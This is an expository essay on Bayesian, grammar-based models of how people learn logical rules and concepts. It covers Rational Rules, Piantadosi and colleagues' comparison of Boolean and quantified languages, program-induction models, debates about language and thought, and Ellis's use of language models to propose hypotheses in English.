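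Grammars can supply priors outside logic too. *Learning as conditional inference*, a chapter of the web book *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, uses one for arithmetic. The learner guesses a function that gives 3 when x is 1, building candidates from x, the digits 0 to 9, plus and minus. Under the chapter's probabilities, the constant "3" is about 19 times as probable as "x + 2", which is 10 times as probable as "1 + 2". Of these three, only "x + 2" also fits a second example, in which the function gives 4 when x is 2.

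### The Rational Rules model

The Rational Rules model, which Goodman and colleagues introduced in 2008, works in the same way but with a different grammar and a more carefully designed prior. It writes every rule as an "or" of "ands", which logicians call disjunctive normal form. Goodman and colleagues compare it to a dictionary entry with several senses, each listing the conditions an object must meet. To generate a rule, the model chooses whether to add a sense and, within each sense, whether to add a condition. For each condition, it chooses a feature and whether that feature must be present or absent.

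In the small grammar, the probability of "and" was 0.2 by decree. Goodman and colleagues thought any such figure arbitrary, so they averaged over all possible values, treating each as equally likely. If a formula makes a two-way choice m times one way and n times the other, the average works out as

m! n! / (m + n + 1)!

The rule "the first feature is absent", for objects with four features, shows how this works. It adds one sense and then stops, which contributes 1/6. Within that sense it adds one condition and then stops, which contributes another 1/6. It picks one feature out of four (1/4) and chooses "absent" over "present" (1/2). The product is 1/288, or about 0.0035. (The article prints 0.0017, apparently a slip.)

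The longer rule "the first and third features are absent, or the second and fourth are" has a prior of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, so it is 58,800 times less probable. If it used the first feature twice and left out the second, its prior would rise to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Averaging has this effect because using a feature once is evidence that the feature is a popular choice, so using it again lowers the prior less. The model therefore tends to favor rules that reuse a few features, much as people do.

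The likelihood allows for examples that the learner should ignore. The model supposes that any example is such an outlier with probability e⁻ᵇ, where b is a number that the modeller sets. An example that a rule gets wrong has to be an outlier, so it contributes a factor of e⁻ᵇ. An example that the rule gets right may or may not be one, and the two probabilities add up to 1. A rule with Q mistakes therefore has a likelihood proportional to

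e^(−bQ)

The small grammar's likelihood has the same form, since a factor of nine per mistake corresponds to a b of about 2.2. Seeing a set of examples N times has the same effect as seeing it once with b multiplied by N. Goodman and colleagues use this to simulate the course of an experiment, with a low b for early learning and a high b for late learning. The equivalence assumes that each repetition is new evidence, which is reasonable if mistakes are random but not if a teacher keeps repeating the same mistake.

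The two rules above come from the set of nine objects in which the short rule makes two mistakes and the long one makes none. The long rule is more probable than the short one only if e²ᵇ exceeds 58,800, which requires b to be above about 5.5. This means the learner must think that fewer than one example in 240 is an outlier. This matches the model's simulations, in which the four most probable formulas at b = 1 all mention a single feature, and the long rule is the most probable at b = 6. Its posterior there is 0.059, against 0.027 for the short rule, so most of the probability is still spread over many other formulas.

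### Random search over formulas

With infinitely many formulas, no one can compute the total that turns the products into posteriors. Goodman and colleagues approximate it by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a kind of random walk that visits each formula in proportion to its posterior probability. The walk does not need the total, because it only ever compares two formulas. It repeats four steps:

1. Start from the current formula, laid out as a tree of the choices that produced it.
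2. Pick one of those choices at random, delete everything that follows from it, and let the grammar grow that part again. The result is a proposal.
3. Divide the proposal's prior times likelihood by the current formula's, and correct for how easily the walk can propose each one from the other.
4. If the result is 1 or more, move to the proposal. If it is less than 1, move with that probability, and otherwise stay put.

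Suppose the walk is at "circle" in the small example and proposes "circle and blue", and the correction makes no difference. After three examples the ratio is 0.00328 / 0.01215, or 0.27, so the walk accepts 27 per cent of such proposals. It always accepts a proposed move back to "circle". After six examples the ratio is 2.43, so the walk always accepts the longer rule and accepts a proposed return only 41 per cent of the time. Accepting some worse formulas keeps the walk from getting stuck at the first decent rule. The walk can reach any formula from any other because the random choice can fall on the root of the tree, which replaces the whole formula.

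To predict how people will classify an object, researchers count how often the formulas along the walk include it. Most of the published predictions are averages over five walks of 30,000 steps each. The walks are a way to compute the model's predictions, and whether people could search in any similar way is a separate question.

Goodman and colleagues suggest that each person ends up with only one rule, or a few, drawn at random in proportion to the posterior. Averaged over a large group, this gives the same predictions as if everyone weighed all the rules at once, but the predictions for individuals differ. In an experiment by Nosofsky and colleagues, participants learned the category from nine examples and then classified seven new objects. A calculation based only on how often the whole group said yes to each object predicts the individual patterns of answers poorly, with an R² of 0.24.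 Rational Rules, with one rule per person and a little random error, reaches 0.85. Each person's answers are related to one another as they would be if that person were following a rule.

### Old findings and a new experiment

The nine-example category was an important test because psychologists had used it as evidence against rules. People had never seen the object with all four features absent, but they put it in the category 82 per cent of the time, about as often as the best of the training examples. Prototype theories explain this easily, since most members of the category differ from that object in only one feature. Rational Rules predicts 95 per cent, because each of the most probable rules requires a feature to be absent, so this object satisfies them all.

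The model also predicts a result that prototype models do not. One training example differs from the prototype in two features, but people classify it correctly more often than two others that differ in only one (78 per cent, against 64 and 61). Researchers had often taken this as evidence that people remember individual examples. Rational Rules predicts it because the first and third features are the best predictors of the category, and this example matches the prototype on both. Across all 16 objects, the model's R² is 0.98. RULEX, an earlier model that looks for a simple rule and then for exceptions to it, also reaches 0.98, and an exemplar model reaches 0.96. Those two models have at least four adjustable parameters each, while Rational Rules has only b. Goodman and colleagues tried eight values of b and used the one that fit best.

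For Shepard's six types, the model predicts error rates of 0, 17, 24, 24, 25 and 48 per cent when b is 3. This is the usual order, even though Goodman and colleagues give Type III a rule with four mentions, the same length as Type II's. The rates for Types III, IV and V are close to the 25 per cent error rate of someone who adopts a one-feature rule and misses its two exceptions among the eight objects. This suggests that the length of the perfect rule hardly matters at that stage of learning, so Vigo's corrections weaken this model much less than they weakened Feldman's measure.

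At b = 1, Type II is harder for the model than Types III, IV and V. One-feature rules are useless in Type II, and the model dismisses mistakes as outliers so readily that longer rules have little advantage. People show the same reversal when they cannot easily separate the features, and so do rhesus monkeys. Goodman and colleagues leave open whether the model's reversal is illuminating or accidental. Nothing in the model connects a high rate of outliers with features that are hard to tell apart, so for now an accident seems at least as likely.

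Prototype models, which place objects in a space of features, predict that a category is easier to learn if a straight boundary separates its members from the rest. Medin and Schwanenflugel found a pair of categories in which the one without such a boundary was easier. Rational Rules predicts this without any fitting, because a rule that mentions features four times describes that category perfectly, while no rule of that length does so for the other. In a different task, two features each predicted the category three times out of four, while a match between two other features predicted it perfectly. People relied on the single features at first and on the match later. Rational Rules makes the same shift as b rises, with an R² of 0.69 for the first round of training and 0.95 for the last, compared with 0.67 and 0.99 for RULEX.

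Researchers had used these categories for decades, and a model might fit them by chance. Goodman and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with randomly chosen training examples. The objects were again amoebas, but with seven features, which gave 128 possible forms. For each species, 47 students saw three to six examples and two non-examples for 15 to 30 seconds, then classified all 128 forms without feedback. Unlike Feldman's participants, they had to classify mostly forms they had not seen.

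With both parameters fixed in advance, the model predicted answers better than guessing on 85 per cent of the 140 runs. On average, it gave a participant's 128 answers a total log-probability of −54, compared with −89 for guessing. This is a typical probability of 0.66 per answer instead of 0.5. Fitting the two parameters to each run raises the typical probability to 0.71. The article also reports an R² of 0.97, calculated by grouping answers by predicted probability and comparing each group's prediction with how often people said yes. This shows that the predicted probabilities are about right, since people say yes roughly 80 per cent of the time when the model predicts 80 per cent. It does not mean that the model predicts nearly every answer correctly.

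Part of the reason is that people settle on different rules. Most of the rules the model inferred from their answers used only one or two of the seven features. One student's answers matched the rule "the fifth feature is absent" 97 per cent of the time. This rule gets one of the five training examples wrong, although an equally short rule about the first feature gets them all right. A model in which each person draws a rule at random can accommodate such a student, but it cannot predict which rule the student will draw.

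The order of the examples also doesn't affect the model's posterior, because multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same product. People, however, give more weight to early examples. Goodman and colleagues suggest that a learner who keeps a few hypotheses and revises them as examples arrive could show this effect, but they did not work out that version in detail.

The results also do not show that this particular grammar is better than other ways of building rules. RULEX builds its rules differently and fits about equally well, and the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same data. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that writing every rule as an "or" of "ands" is itself a hypothesis about how people put rules together. Goodman and colleagues adopted this form for simplicity and do not endorse it as the correct grammar of concepts. They sketch two alternatives,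 one that builds concepts from "if … then" laws and another that states a rule followed by a list of exceptions.

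## Which logical operations people use when they learn rules

Rational Rules and RULEX build their rules differently but fit the classic experiments about equally well, so a good fit to those data is weak evidence about which operations people have. To address this, Piantadosi and colleagues taught people a much wider range of concepts and compared how well many possible sets of primitive operations fit the same answers. Other researchers have since used these data to test neural networks and large language models.

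### How difficulty can reveal the primitives

A rule's length depends on the learner's primitives, so the rules that people find hard can reveal which primitives they have. A learner without exclusive-or needs four or five connectives to express "red or square, but not both", depending on the phrasing, and should find it harder than "red or square", which needs only one. If the learner has exclusive-or, both rules need only one connective and should be about equally hard.

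This is a version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colors for emeralds first examined after the date. How simple a rule is depends on which concepts are primitive. Someone who starts with "green" and "blue" needs a date to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

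Philosophers ask why anyone is entitled to predict green emeralds rather than grue ones. Piantadosi and colleagues instead use this puzzle as an experimental tool. They note that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, comes close to avoiding the puzzle. Changing the programming language changes this length by no more than a fixed amount. That amount matters little for very long programs, but it can easily be larger than a rule of three or four symbols.

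### The wudsy experiment

Piantadosi and colleagues told 1,596 online participants that whether an object was wudsy might depend on the other objects in its set. For each concept, a participant saw 25 sets of one to five objects, which came in three shapes, three colours and three sizes. After judging every object in a set, they saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen from then on. Each concept required about 75 judgements, and participants had to wait five seconds after any set in which they made a mistake. A computer drew the sets at random, so that people would not treat them as examples a teacher had picked to be helpful. Each concept had two sequences of sets, and about 20 people completed each sequence.

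There were 108 concepts, although *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) counts 112 for the same 1,596 people. According to *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, 34 of the 108 were Boolean. The others required participants to compare objects, as in "the same shape as a blue object" or "the only blue object". Piantadosi and colleagues chose the concepts by hand to cover the operations that interested them, and acknowledge that the list may not be representative of human concepts.

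People answered correctly 78 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the objects and said "yes" at the right overall rate would have scored 56 per cent. "Circle or blue" was harder than "circle and blue", as in older experiments, and also harder than "blue or green", which mentions only colour. The hardest third of the list contained no Boolean concepts, but some rules that compare objects were easy, such as "one of the smallest".

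Average accuracy rises gradually over the 25 sets, but an individual's accuracy often does not. A typical successful participant makes mistakes until some point, then appears to grasp the concept and answers almost perfectly from then on. The average is smooth because people reach that point at different times. On the harder concepts, only a few participants ever reach it. The rest still answer systematically, and many make the same mistakes about the same objects.

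"Circle or blue, but not both" was harder than "circle or blue", but the difference in accuracy isn't enough to show that people lack a primitive for exclusive-or. Guessing produces different scores on different concepts, and 25 random sets may be more informative about one rule than about another. People can also do well with the wrong rule. Someone who learns "one of the largest" when the right rule is "the only largest" makes mistakes only when objects tie for largest. Piantadosi and colleagues therefore tried to predict people's answers about individual objects instead of their overall scores.

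### Comparing Boolean languages

For each candidate set of primitives, they built a Bayesian learner similar to Rational Rules. They fitted its parameters, such as the prior probability of each primitive, to people's answers on one sequence for each concept and tested its predictions on the other sequence. The table shows most of the results for the Boolean concepts. The third column gives the difference between each model's log-probability for the answers in the test sequences and the best model's.

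| Language or model | What it contains | Points behind the best | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Boolean | "And", "or", "not", "if … then", "if and only if" | 0 | 0.88 |
| Biconditional | "And", "or", "not", "if and only if" | 8 | 0.88 |
| Conjunctive normal form | Every rule is an "and" of "ors" | 36 | 0.89 |
| Disjunctive normal form | Every rule is an "or" of "ands" | 47 | 0.89 |
| Simple Boolean | "And", "or", "not" | 130 | 0.87 |
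| Horn clauses | Rules of the form "if A and B and …, then C" | 185 | 0.87 |
| NAND | Only "not both" | 519 | 0.84 |
| No simplicity bias | Full Boolean, with all formulas equally probable at the start | 2,825 | 0.77 |
| Exemplar model | Similarity to earlier sets | 7,338 | 0.55 |
| Features only | Single features, with no connectives | 15,374 | 0.54 |

The preference for short rules matters far more than the choice of connectives. Without that preference, even the best language loses nearly all its ability to predict which concepts people find hard on average (R² falls from 0.60 to 0.06). The NAND language is the clearest evidence that the method can distinguish between languages with the same expressive power. It can express every rule that the full Boolean language can, but the rules it expresses briefly are not the ones people find easy. However, few people would have expected NAND to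 fit well, and the choice among more plausible languages is much less clear.

The four best languages cannot be reliably ranked. When Piantadosi and colleagues repeated the fitting procedure, a random search that takes about 50 processor-days, the order of the top four changed, although all four stayed ahead of the rest. The full Boolean language's lead of eight points means that it makes the test answers about 4,000 times as probable as its nearest rival does, but that lead is summed over thousands of answers.

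Piantadosi and colleagues conclude that people probably have a richer set of connectives than "and", "or" and "not". The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against NAND. The full Boolean language and the simple one did not differ significantly in a statistical test that compared the models answer by answer. The simple language also predicts the average difficulty of each concept somewhat better, with an R² of 0.70 against 0.60.

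These two languages differ mainly in how they express exclusive-or. A learner with "if and only if" can express "circle or blue, but not both" as "circle if and only if not blue", which is longer than "circle or blue" but shorter than any equivalent in the simple language. People's answers fit the language with "if and only if" slightly better, so exclusive-or may be harder for them than "or" but easier than the simple language predicts. Even for concepts that need exclusive-or, the two languages predict similar learning curves.

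Carcassi and Szymanik (2023), in *The Boolean Language of Thought is recoverable from learning data*, simulated experiments of this type to see whether researchers could work out a learner's language from its answers. In principle, researchers could do so accurately for the vast majority of Boolean languages, but success depended crucially on the design of the experiment, and languages with more operators took more data to recover. If people have a rich set of operators, this need for more data may partly explain why it is hard to say which ones they have.

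The exemplar model's poor result may be weaker evidence for rules than it seems. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) says that Bayesian language-of-thought models have far outstripped the alternatives based on similarity and prototypes. But this exemplar model compares each new set as a whole with earlier sets, pairing up their objects as well as it can, and Piantadosi and colleagues admit that it is hard to know how an exemplar theory should apply to sets. Whether an object fits a Boolean concept does not depend on the other objects in the set. There are only 27 kinds of object, so a model that compared single objects might have been a much stronger rival.

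The fitted priors give another reason for caution. In the full Boolean language, "blue" was much more probable than the other colours, and "circle" was roughly twice as probable as the other shapes. These differences seem more likely to reflect the list of concepts, in which blue and circles appear far more often than the alternatives, than a bias among the participants. Piantadosi and colleagues interpret them as such a bias, but they had shuffled the colours and shapes from one participant to the next, so a real preference for blue should have averaged out. Testing on new sequences would not expose this problem because, as *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* points out, those sequences teach the same concepts as the ones used for fitting.

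### Noise and discounted examples

The good fit also depends on generous allowances for human error. In the model's likelihood, some labels follow the rule and the others are random. The fitted values imply that slightly under half the labels follow the rule, although every label was actually correct. A random label agrees with a rule about half the time, so the modelled learner expects even the true rule to predict only about three in four labels correctly. One wrong prediction therefore makes a rule only three times less probable relative to a rule that labels the object correctly (0.75 / 0.25 = 3).

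The modelled learner also gives less weight to older examples. A set five places back counts about a fifth as much as the latest one, and a set ten places back about a tenth. All 25 sets together therefore count for less than four sets at full weight (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/25 ≈ 3.8). Positive examples keep their weight better than negative ones. Piantadosi and colleagues call this memory decay, but participants didn't need to remember the earlier answers, which were still on the screen. Perhaps people seldom looked back, or found 20 or more labelled sets too much to check.

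Piantadosi and colleagues concede that a "pure" Bayesian model might leave out memory decay, but they included it in case people do not reason with perfect memory. The fitted values suggest that people's memory is far from perfect. This barely affects the comparison between languages, since every language had the same allowances. But it weakens the article's broader conclusion that people combine a language of thought with approximately ideal statistical inference, because an ideal learner would soon notice that the feedback was never wrong.

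### "Every", "some" and "exactly one"

For most of the 108 concepts, whether an object belongs depends on the other objects in its set, so no Boolean language can state them. Piantadosi and colleagues started with the full Boolean language and either added or left out each of four families of primitives, which gave 16 languages. All 16 also included ways to compare two objects, for instance by size, and to define a new test inside a rule, as in "there is another object that is blue and has the same shape as this one".

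- The first-order quantifiers are "every object" and "some object".
- The quantifier "at most one object" forms a family of its own.
- The small-number quantifiers are "exactly one", "exactly two" and "exactly three".
- The second-order quantifiers range over features instead of objects, as in "there is some colour that every object has".

The best language added the first-order quantifiers and "at most one". It beat the full Boolean language by 2,821 points on the test sequences and raised the R² from 0.58 to 0.66. Adding the small-number quantifiers as well made the fit 73 points worse. That difference was statistically significant, but Piantadosi and colleagues warn that the ranking of the top languages depends partly on how the data happened to be split, and that few of their concepts involve counting. They still regard the small numbers as possible primitives.

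Whether these quantifiers are primitives matters because "exactly one" is cumbersome to build from "every" and "some". "Exactly one object is blue" becomes "there is a blue object, and every blue object is that object". Piantadosi and colleagues tested a learner without a primitive for "exactly one" on the concept "exactly one other object is the same colour". It converged on "another object is the same colour" and did not find the right rule within 25 sets. People also found exact numbers hard, and their accuracy was lower on "exactly one object is blue" than on any other concept.

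Second-order quantifiers made the fit worse in every combination. The quantifiers tested were weak, because they ranged only over the nine features in the experiment. For example, "there is some colour that every object has" meant the same as "every object is blue, or every object is green, or every object is yellow". The result therefore concerns whether people find such rules natural, not whether they can think about properties in general. Piantadosi and colleagues stress the same limit for all their findings. People can understand NAND, and presumably second-order thoughts too, but they do not seem to use them when they learn a rule from examples.

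An R² of 0.66 is well below the 0.88 for Boolean concepts alone. Either the languages describe people's thinking about quantifiers less well, or people's answers vary more when the rules are hard. Many participants never learned these rules. When the rule was "blue, and another object has the same shape", they may have learned just "blue", which usually gives the right answer because another object often does have the same shape. A Boolean language can predict that mistake as well as a richer one can, so most of the concepts with quantifiers do not help distinguish the two kinds of language.

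The evidence for quantifiers comes mainly from rules that people learn fairly quickly even though no Boolean formula expresses them, such as "another object is the same colour". For the first few sets of objects, a language with quantifiers and one without predict people's answers equally well, because people have not yet seen enough evidence to infer a quantifier. After that, people's answers match the predictions of the language with quantifiers.

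### Two rules that people called "tallest"

After the fifth, tenth and last sets, participants wrote down what they thought "wudsy" meant. Participants learning a rule that applies only to a single tallest object wrote "tallest", and so did participants learning a rule that also applies to objects tied for tallest. Piantadosi and colleagues found such descriptions too ambiguous to analyse, but took the ambiguity as some evidence that people had not represented the rules in natural language, since the word "tallest" does not distinguish between the two rules.

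This is weak evidence. People often write less than they think, especially in online tasks, and English can express the difference easily, as in "tallest, but not if there is a tie". The inference also depends on the two groups having learned different rules. As Piantadosi and colleagues point out, people can score well on one of these rules by learning the other, so some participants in both groups may have had the same rule in mind. To find out, one would have to check whether people who wrote the same word gave different answers about ties.

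### Rules with variables

Piantadosi and colleagues assumed that every primitive in a rule adds to its complexity, but variables may be an exception. In an experiment by Gary Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-olds who had heard syllable patterns such as "ga ti ga" recognised the same pattern in "wo fe wo", which contains none of the same syllables. Overall resemblance to the sounds they had heard can't explain this. A learner could do it by storing the first syllable, whatever it is, under a label, called a variable, and comparing it with the third.

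Overlan, Jacobs and Piantadosi (2017), in *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction*, studied rules of this kind with 120 adults and pictures of objects built from five possible parts. Each participant saw three examples of one concept and then judged 24 objects, including at least one of the examples. In the ABA concept, the outer parts match and the middle one differs. In xBB, the first part is always one particular part and the other two match each other. In ABC, all three parts differ. The last concept, Ring, has four identical parts around a different one.

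The model represents each concept as a small program that generates examples. For ABA, the program works as follows:

1. Pick a part at random and store it as the first variable.
2. Pick one of the remaining parts at random and store it as the second variable.
3. Output the first variable, the second, and the first again.

With five parts, this program can produce 20 objects, each with a probability of 1/20, because the middle part must differ from the outer ones. A simpler program that lets all three match can produce 25 objects, each with a probability of 1/25. Three ABA examples are therefore about twice as probable under the stricter program ((25/20)³ ≈ 1.95). This preference for narrow rules is called the size principle, but the higher prior favors the simpler program. The model averages over both programs, so it correctly predicts that people will sometimes accept three identical parts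 as a member of the ABA concept.

Most of the correlations between the program model's predictions and people's answers were above 0.9. Two exemplar models, one of which measured visual similarity with an image-recognition network, explained roughly half as much of the variation. About half the participants accepted an ABA object whose parts had not appeared in any of the examples, but the exemplar models gave it a low probability because it looks unlike all of them. The program model had trouble with xBB, where participants accepted some objects that began with a different part even though the model gave those objects almost no chance. Overlan, Jacobs and Piantadosi (2016) had already noted that people often generalise more broadly than the size principle would suggest, in an earlier account of part of the same research, *A Hierarchical Probabilistic Language-of-Thought Model of Human Visual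 Concept Learning*.

Overlan and colleagues compared two versions of the model to test whether learners treat a rule as less probable when it uses variables. In the main version, the program always stores each part in a variable before using it. In the other, storing is optional, so rules without variables are shorter and have a higher prior. The two versions make similar predictions for three of the concepts but differ on ABC. When variables are optional, the most probable rule is "any three parts", which needs no variables, and the model accepts almost anything. People instead required three different parts, as if using variables did not make a rule less probable. The main version predicts this because its variables lower every rule's prior by the same amount.

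If this is right, a measure of complexity that counts every symbol will overstate the difficulty of rules with variables. But the finding depends on a single concept and on the answers of the 23 participants who remained in that group after exclusions. Overlan and colleagues also chose the model's three other primitives (picking a part, removing a part from the options and joining parts together) without testing them against alternatives.

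### Primitives that change during an experiment

All these comparisons assume that a participant's language stays the same from one concept to the next. Tano, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought*, tested whether brief practice could change it. Their objects had four coloured lights, each on or off, which makes 16 combinations. A participant saw all 16 at once, with the members of the concept outlined in bold, and then had to pick out the members from a shuffled display. The researchers measured difficulty as the total time until the participant made no mistakes.

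After an easy first concept, 23 people practised on three concepts that can be described briefly only with exclusive-or, such as "exactly one of these two lights is on". The other 21 practised on concepts that use "and" and "or". The lights that mattered changed each time, so nobody could benefit from watching a particular colour. Both groups then learned the same two test concepts.

| Test concept | After exclusive-or practice | After "and" and "or" practice |
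|---|---|---|
| One light is on, and exactly one of two others is on | 111 seconds | 214 seconds |
| One light is on, and at least one of two others is on | 143 seconds | 76 seconds |

Each group was almost twice as fast on the concept that resembled its practice. Tano and colleagues explain this with a grammar that changes after every concept. Exclusive-or starts with a weight of about 0.0001, while the other operations start at 1. After each concept, an operation's weight increases by the expected number of times the learner used it, averaged over all the formulas that fit. The first exclusive-or concept takes 3 symbols with the operation and 7 without it. This difference is too small to overcome the low starting weight, so the model mostly uses the long formula, and the weight of exclusive-or rises only a little. The next concept takes 5 symbols with the operation and 19 without it, so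 the weight rises sharply. By the first test concept, exclusive-or is about as available as "and".

For the group that practised exclusive-or, this model's R² for learning times was 0.96, compared with 0.73 for a model whose grammar never changes. For the other group, the two models did about equally well (0.72 and 0.71). Each figure comes from only six concepts, so the difference in test times between the groups is the more reliable result. But that difference may have arisen because people looked first for the kind of pattern they had just seen, without gaining a new symbol. The experiment also had no group that skipped both kinds of practice, so it cannot show how much of each difference comes from one group speeding up and how much from the other slowing down.

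On either explanation, practice on a few concepts changed which rules people found easy, which affects what we can conclude from the 2016 comparison. Tano and colleagues argue that one language may fit better than another because of the participants' experience, both before and during the experiment, rather than a fixed feature of the mind. They think NAND does badly only because it is not very useful for describing the world people live in. Piantadosi and colleagues could accept much of this, since they allow that adults' primitives may include operations learned in childhood. But their participants learned an average of four concepts each, and one person learned 80, while their model treated every concept as if it were the first. Tano and colleagues found an effect of practice in a session that lasted about 21 minutes.

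## Natural language as the format for hypotheses

Every logical model of rule learning depends on a list of primitives that a researcher chose in advance, and people's answers only partly reveal what should be on that list. English already has a much longer list, including "tallest", "most" and "the only one", and a grammar for combining them.

Researchers disagree about what part natural language plays in thinking. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *The Cognitive Functions of Language* (2002) that some thoughts consist of natural-language sentences. The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke (2013) holds that people use symbol systems, especially language, to combine the contents of separate mental systems that develop early in life. The computer scientist Kevin Ellis proposes more modestly, in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, that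 English is a useful stand-in for an inner language when researchers model learners. Ellis could be right even if nobody thinks in English, so a successful model of this kind is not automatically evidence for Carruthers or Spelke.

### Thoughts made of sentences

In small studies by Hurlburt, participants wore headphones that beeped at random moments of the day, and noted what was going through their minds at each beep. Most reported inner speech at more than half of the beeps. Many cognitive scientists would regard this inner speech as a by-product, because they think language carries thoughts into and out of the mind while thinking happens in some other format. Carruthers argues that some of our thinking takes place in inner speech.

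Almost everyone accepts that people need language to acquire concepts such as "electron", but once acquired, such a concept could have a format that has nothing to do with language. Carruthers also rejects the claim that all conceptual thought takes place in language. Apes keep track of who is friendly with whom, and early humans, presumably without language, planned their stone tools two or more strikes ahead.

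Carruthers does defend the claim that language is the medium of thoughts that combine different subjects. This claim assumes that the mind contains specialised modules, each producing thoughts about one subject, such as physical objects, other minds or the geometry of a room. Suppose the geometry module produces the thought that the food is in the corner with the long wall on the left, and another module produces the thought that the food is by the blue wall. The language system can put both into sentences and merge them into "The food is in the corner with the long blue wall on the left", because English grammar allows another adjective before "wall". The merged sentence need not be heard in the mind. Carruthers places it at a level of grammar that the linguist Noam Chomsky calls Logical Form, which has words and structure but no sounds. When the mind adds the sounds, the thought normally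 becomes conscious.

Carruthers's account only partly replaces the language of thought. He describes what the modules send to the language system as mentalese, so the inner language remains in place within each module's subject. The account implies less about rule learning than one might expect. A single module might handle "blue or a circle" without any help from English, because the rule mentions only the visible properties of objects. The clearest prediction concerns rules that mix subjects, such as "blue and to the left of the long wall". Carruthers also suggests a further role for inner speech. Someone who has taken a course in logic may be able to make certain inferences only by going through the sentences, and an adult puzzling over the meaning of "wudsy" may well do something similar.

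### Combining what infants already know

*Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024), a summary of Spelke's 2022 book, describes six systems of "core knowledge" that infants have before they can talk, which cover places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. These systems work automatically and unconsciously from very early in life, and many animals seem to share them. They also have gaps. For example, young infants appear to see a person's movement either as an action with a goal or as a social gesture, but never as both at once, even though their parents constantly handle objects and engage with people at the same time.

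Older children have concepts that need more than one of these systems. According to Spelke, infants begin to combine their representations of objects, actions and visual forms into a system of kinds of objects by the end of the first year, which prepares them to learn about tools. Four-year-olds combine kinds with their core sense of number to arrive at the natural numbers and learn to count. Animals share the core systems, so those systems alone can't explain why people go further. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, attributes the productive combination of these systems to natural language.

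Like Fodor, Spelke gives the learner a stock of innate representations. They disagree about what combines them. Fodor thinks the inner language can do this from the start, while Spelke thinks children can't combine them freely until they learn a natural language such as English. Spelke's claim is about development, and it leaves open whether a concept still depends on words once a child has formed it. Krøjgaard, Sonne and Kingo (2024), in *More than language is needed to represent and combine different core knowledge*, question whether language is enough. Their doubt is compatible with a weaker version of Spelke's view, in which language is one of several things needed.

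### The corner by the blue wall

The best-known evidence for the views of both Carruthers and Spelke comes from experiments on how people and animals find their bearings. Cheng let rats discover food in a rectangular box, took them out, disoriented them, and put them back with the food hidden. The rats searched equally often in the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same arrangement of long and short walls. They did not use the colours, patterns and smells that distinguished the two corners. Hermer and Spelke found the same behaviour in young children. Older children and adults go straight to the correct corner. The only significant predictor of children's success was whether they spontaneously used phrases that join a direction to an object's property, such as "left of the red one". Age, vocabulary size and non-verbal intelligence did not predict it.

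Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues then gave adults the same problem while keeping their language system busy. In one condition, they repeated speech they heard through headphones, and in another they reproduced a rhythm with their hands. The experimenters made the rhythm task at least as demanding on working memory as the speech task. Repeating speech severely disrupted people's ability to combine geometry with colour, but reproducing the rhythm had little effect. People repeating speech could still find an object when a landmark alone was enough to locate it.

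Carruthers discusses two awkward findings. Chickens and monkeys can solve this kind of problem without language, and more four-year-olds succeed in a room of 8 by 12 feet than in one of 4 by 6. Carruthers suggests that the longer walk in the larger room gives children who are only just able to form the right sentence the time and motive to do so. The animals might use the two cues one after the other. A monkey could first turn towards the blue wall and then choose a corner by its geometry, without ever having a thought that contains both. This reply weakens the evidence from adults, who could also solve the problem in two steps. The experiment with repeated speech would then show that adults rely on language somewhere in the task, perhaps to keep the steps in order, but not that they use a sentence to join colour to geometry.

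A study of number has a similar weakness. Spelke and Tsivkin taught bilingual students new arithmetic, some of it in Russian and some in English. The students recalled exact numbers better in the language in which they had learned them, but recalled approximate numbers and non-numerical facts equally well in both. Carruthers takes this to mean that people represent exact numbers in a particular natural language. But the students may have memorised the answers as phrases, as children memorise multiplication tables. People could store an answer in words and still have concepts of exact number in some other format.

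### Searching for a rule among sentences

Engineers have tested English as a format for hypotheses without taking a position on human thought. In *Learning with Latent Language*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2017) trained neural networks on thousands of small problems that came with descriptions. One network learned to apply a description to a new case, and another learned to propose descriptions from examples. On a new problem with no description, the second network wrote several candidates and the first tested them on the examples. The system then kept the description w with the smallest total error, Σ Loss(y, f(x; w)), where f(x; w) is the first network's prediction for input x under that description and y is the right answer. In one task, the system was given four pictures that fitted a concept such as "a blue shape near a yellow triangle" and had to decide whether a fifth fitted. It was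 right 70 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the best network that did not express its hypothesis in words. The chosen descriptions rarely matched the true ones. Some were alternative wordings, and others captured only part of the concept, such as the presence of a circle, when that part was enough to decide the case.

This system commits to a single description, so it cannot assign a probability of 70 per cent to one rule and 30 per cent to another. Ellis adds such probabilities.

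### How Ellis's model works

Ellis borrows a worry from Spelke called the "curse of a compositional mind". If concepts combine freely, the number of combinations explodes, and a learner could spend a lifetime on rules that nobody would ever want. A large language model has absorbed a great deal of text about which combinations people do express, so it can suggest sensible candidates at once. The procedure has five steps:

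1. The language model reads the examples and writes a batch of candidate rules in English.
2. A second call to a language model translates each rule into a short Python program.
3. The computer runs each program on the examples, which gives the rule's likelihood.
4. The model removes duplicate rules and weights each remaining one by its prior times its likelihood.
5. To judge a new item, the model adds up the weights of the rules that include it.

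In symbols, with C for a candidate rule and X₁ to X_K for the examples, the weight of a rule is

w(C) = p(C) × p(X₁ | C) × … × p(X_K | C) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same product over all the proposed rules. The probability that a new item belongs to the concept is

P(item belongs) = Σ w(C), summed over the rules C that include the item.

This is Bayes' rule, as in the logical models, except that the sum covers only the rules the language model proposed. If the right rule is not among them, reweighting cannot recover it.

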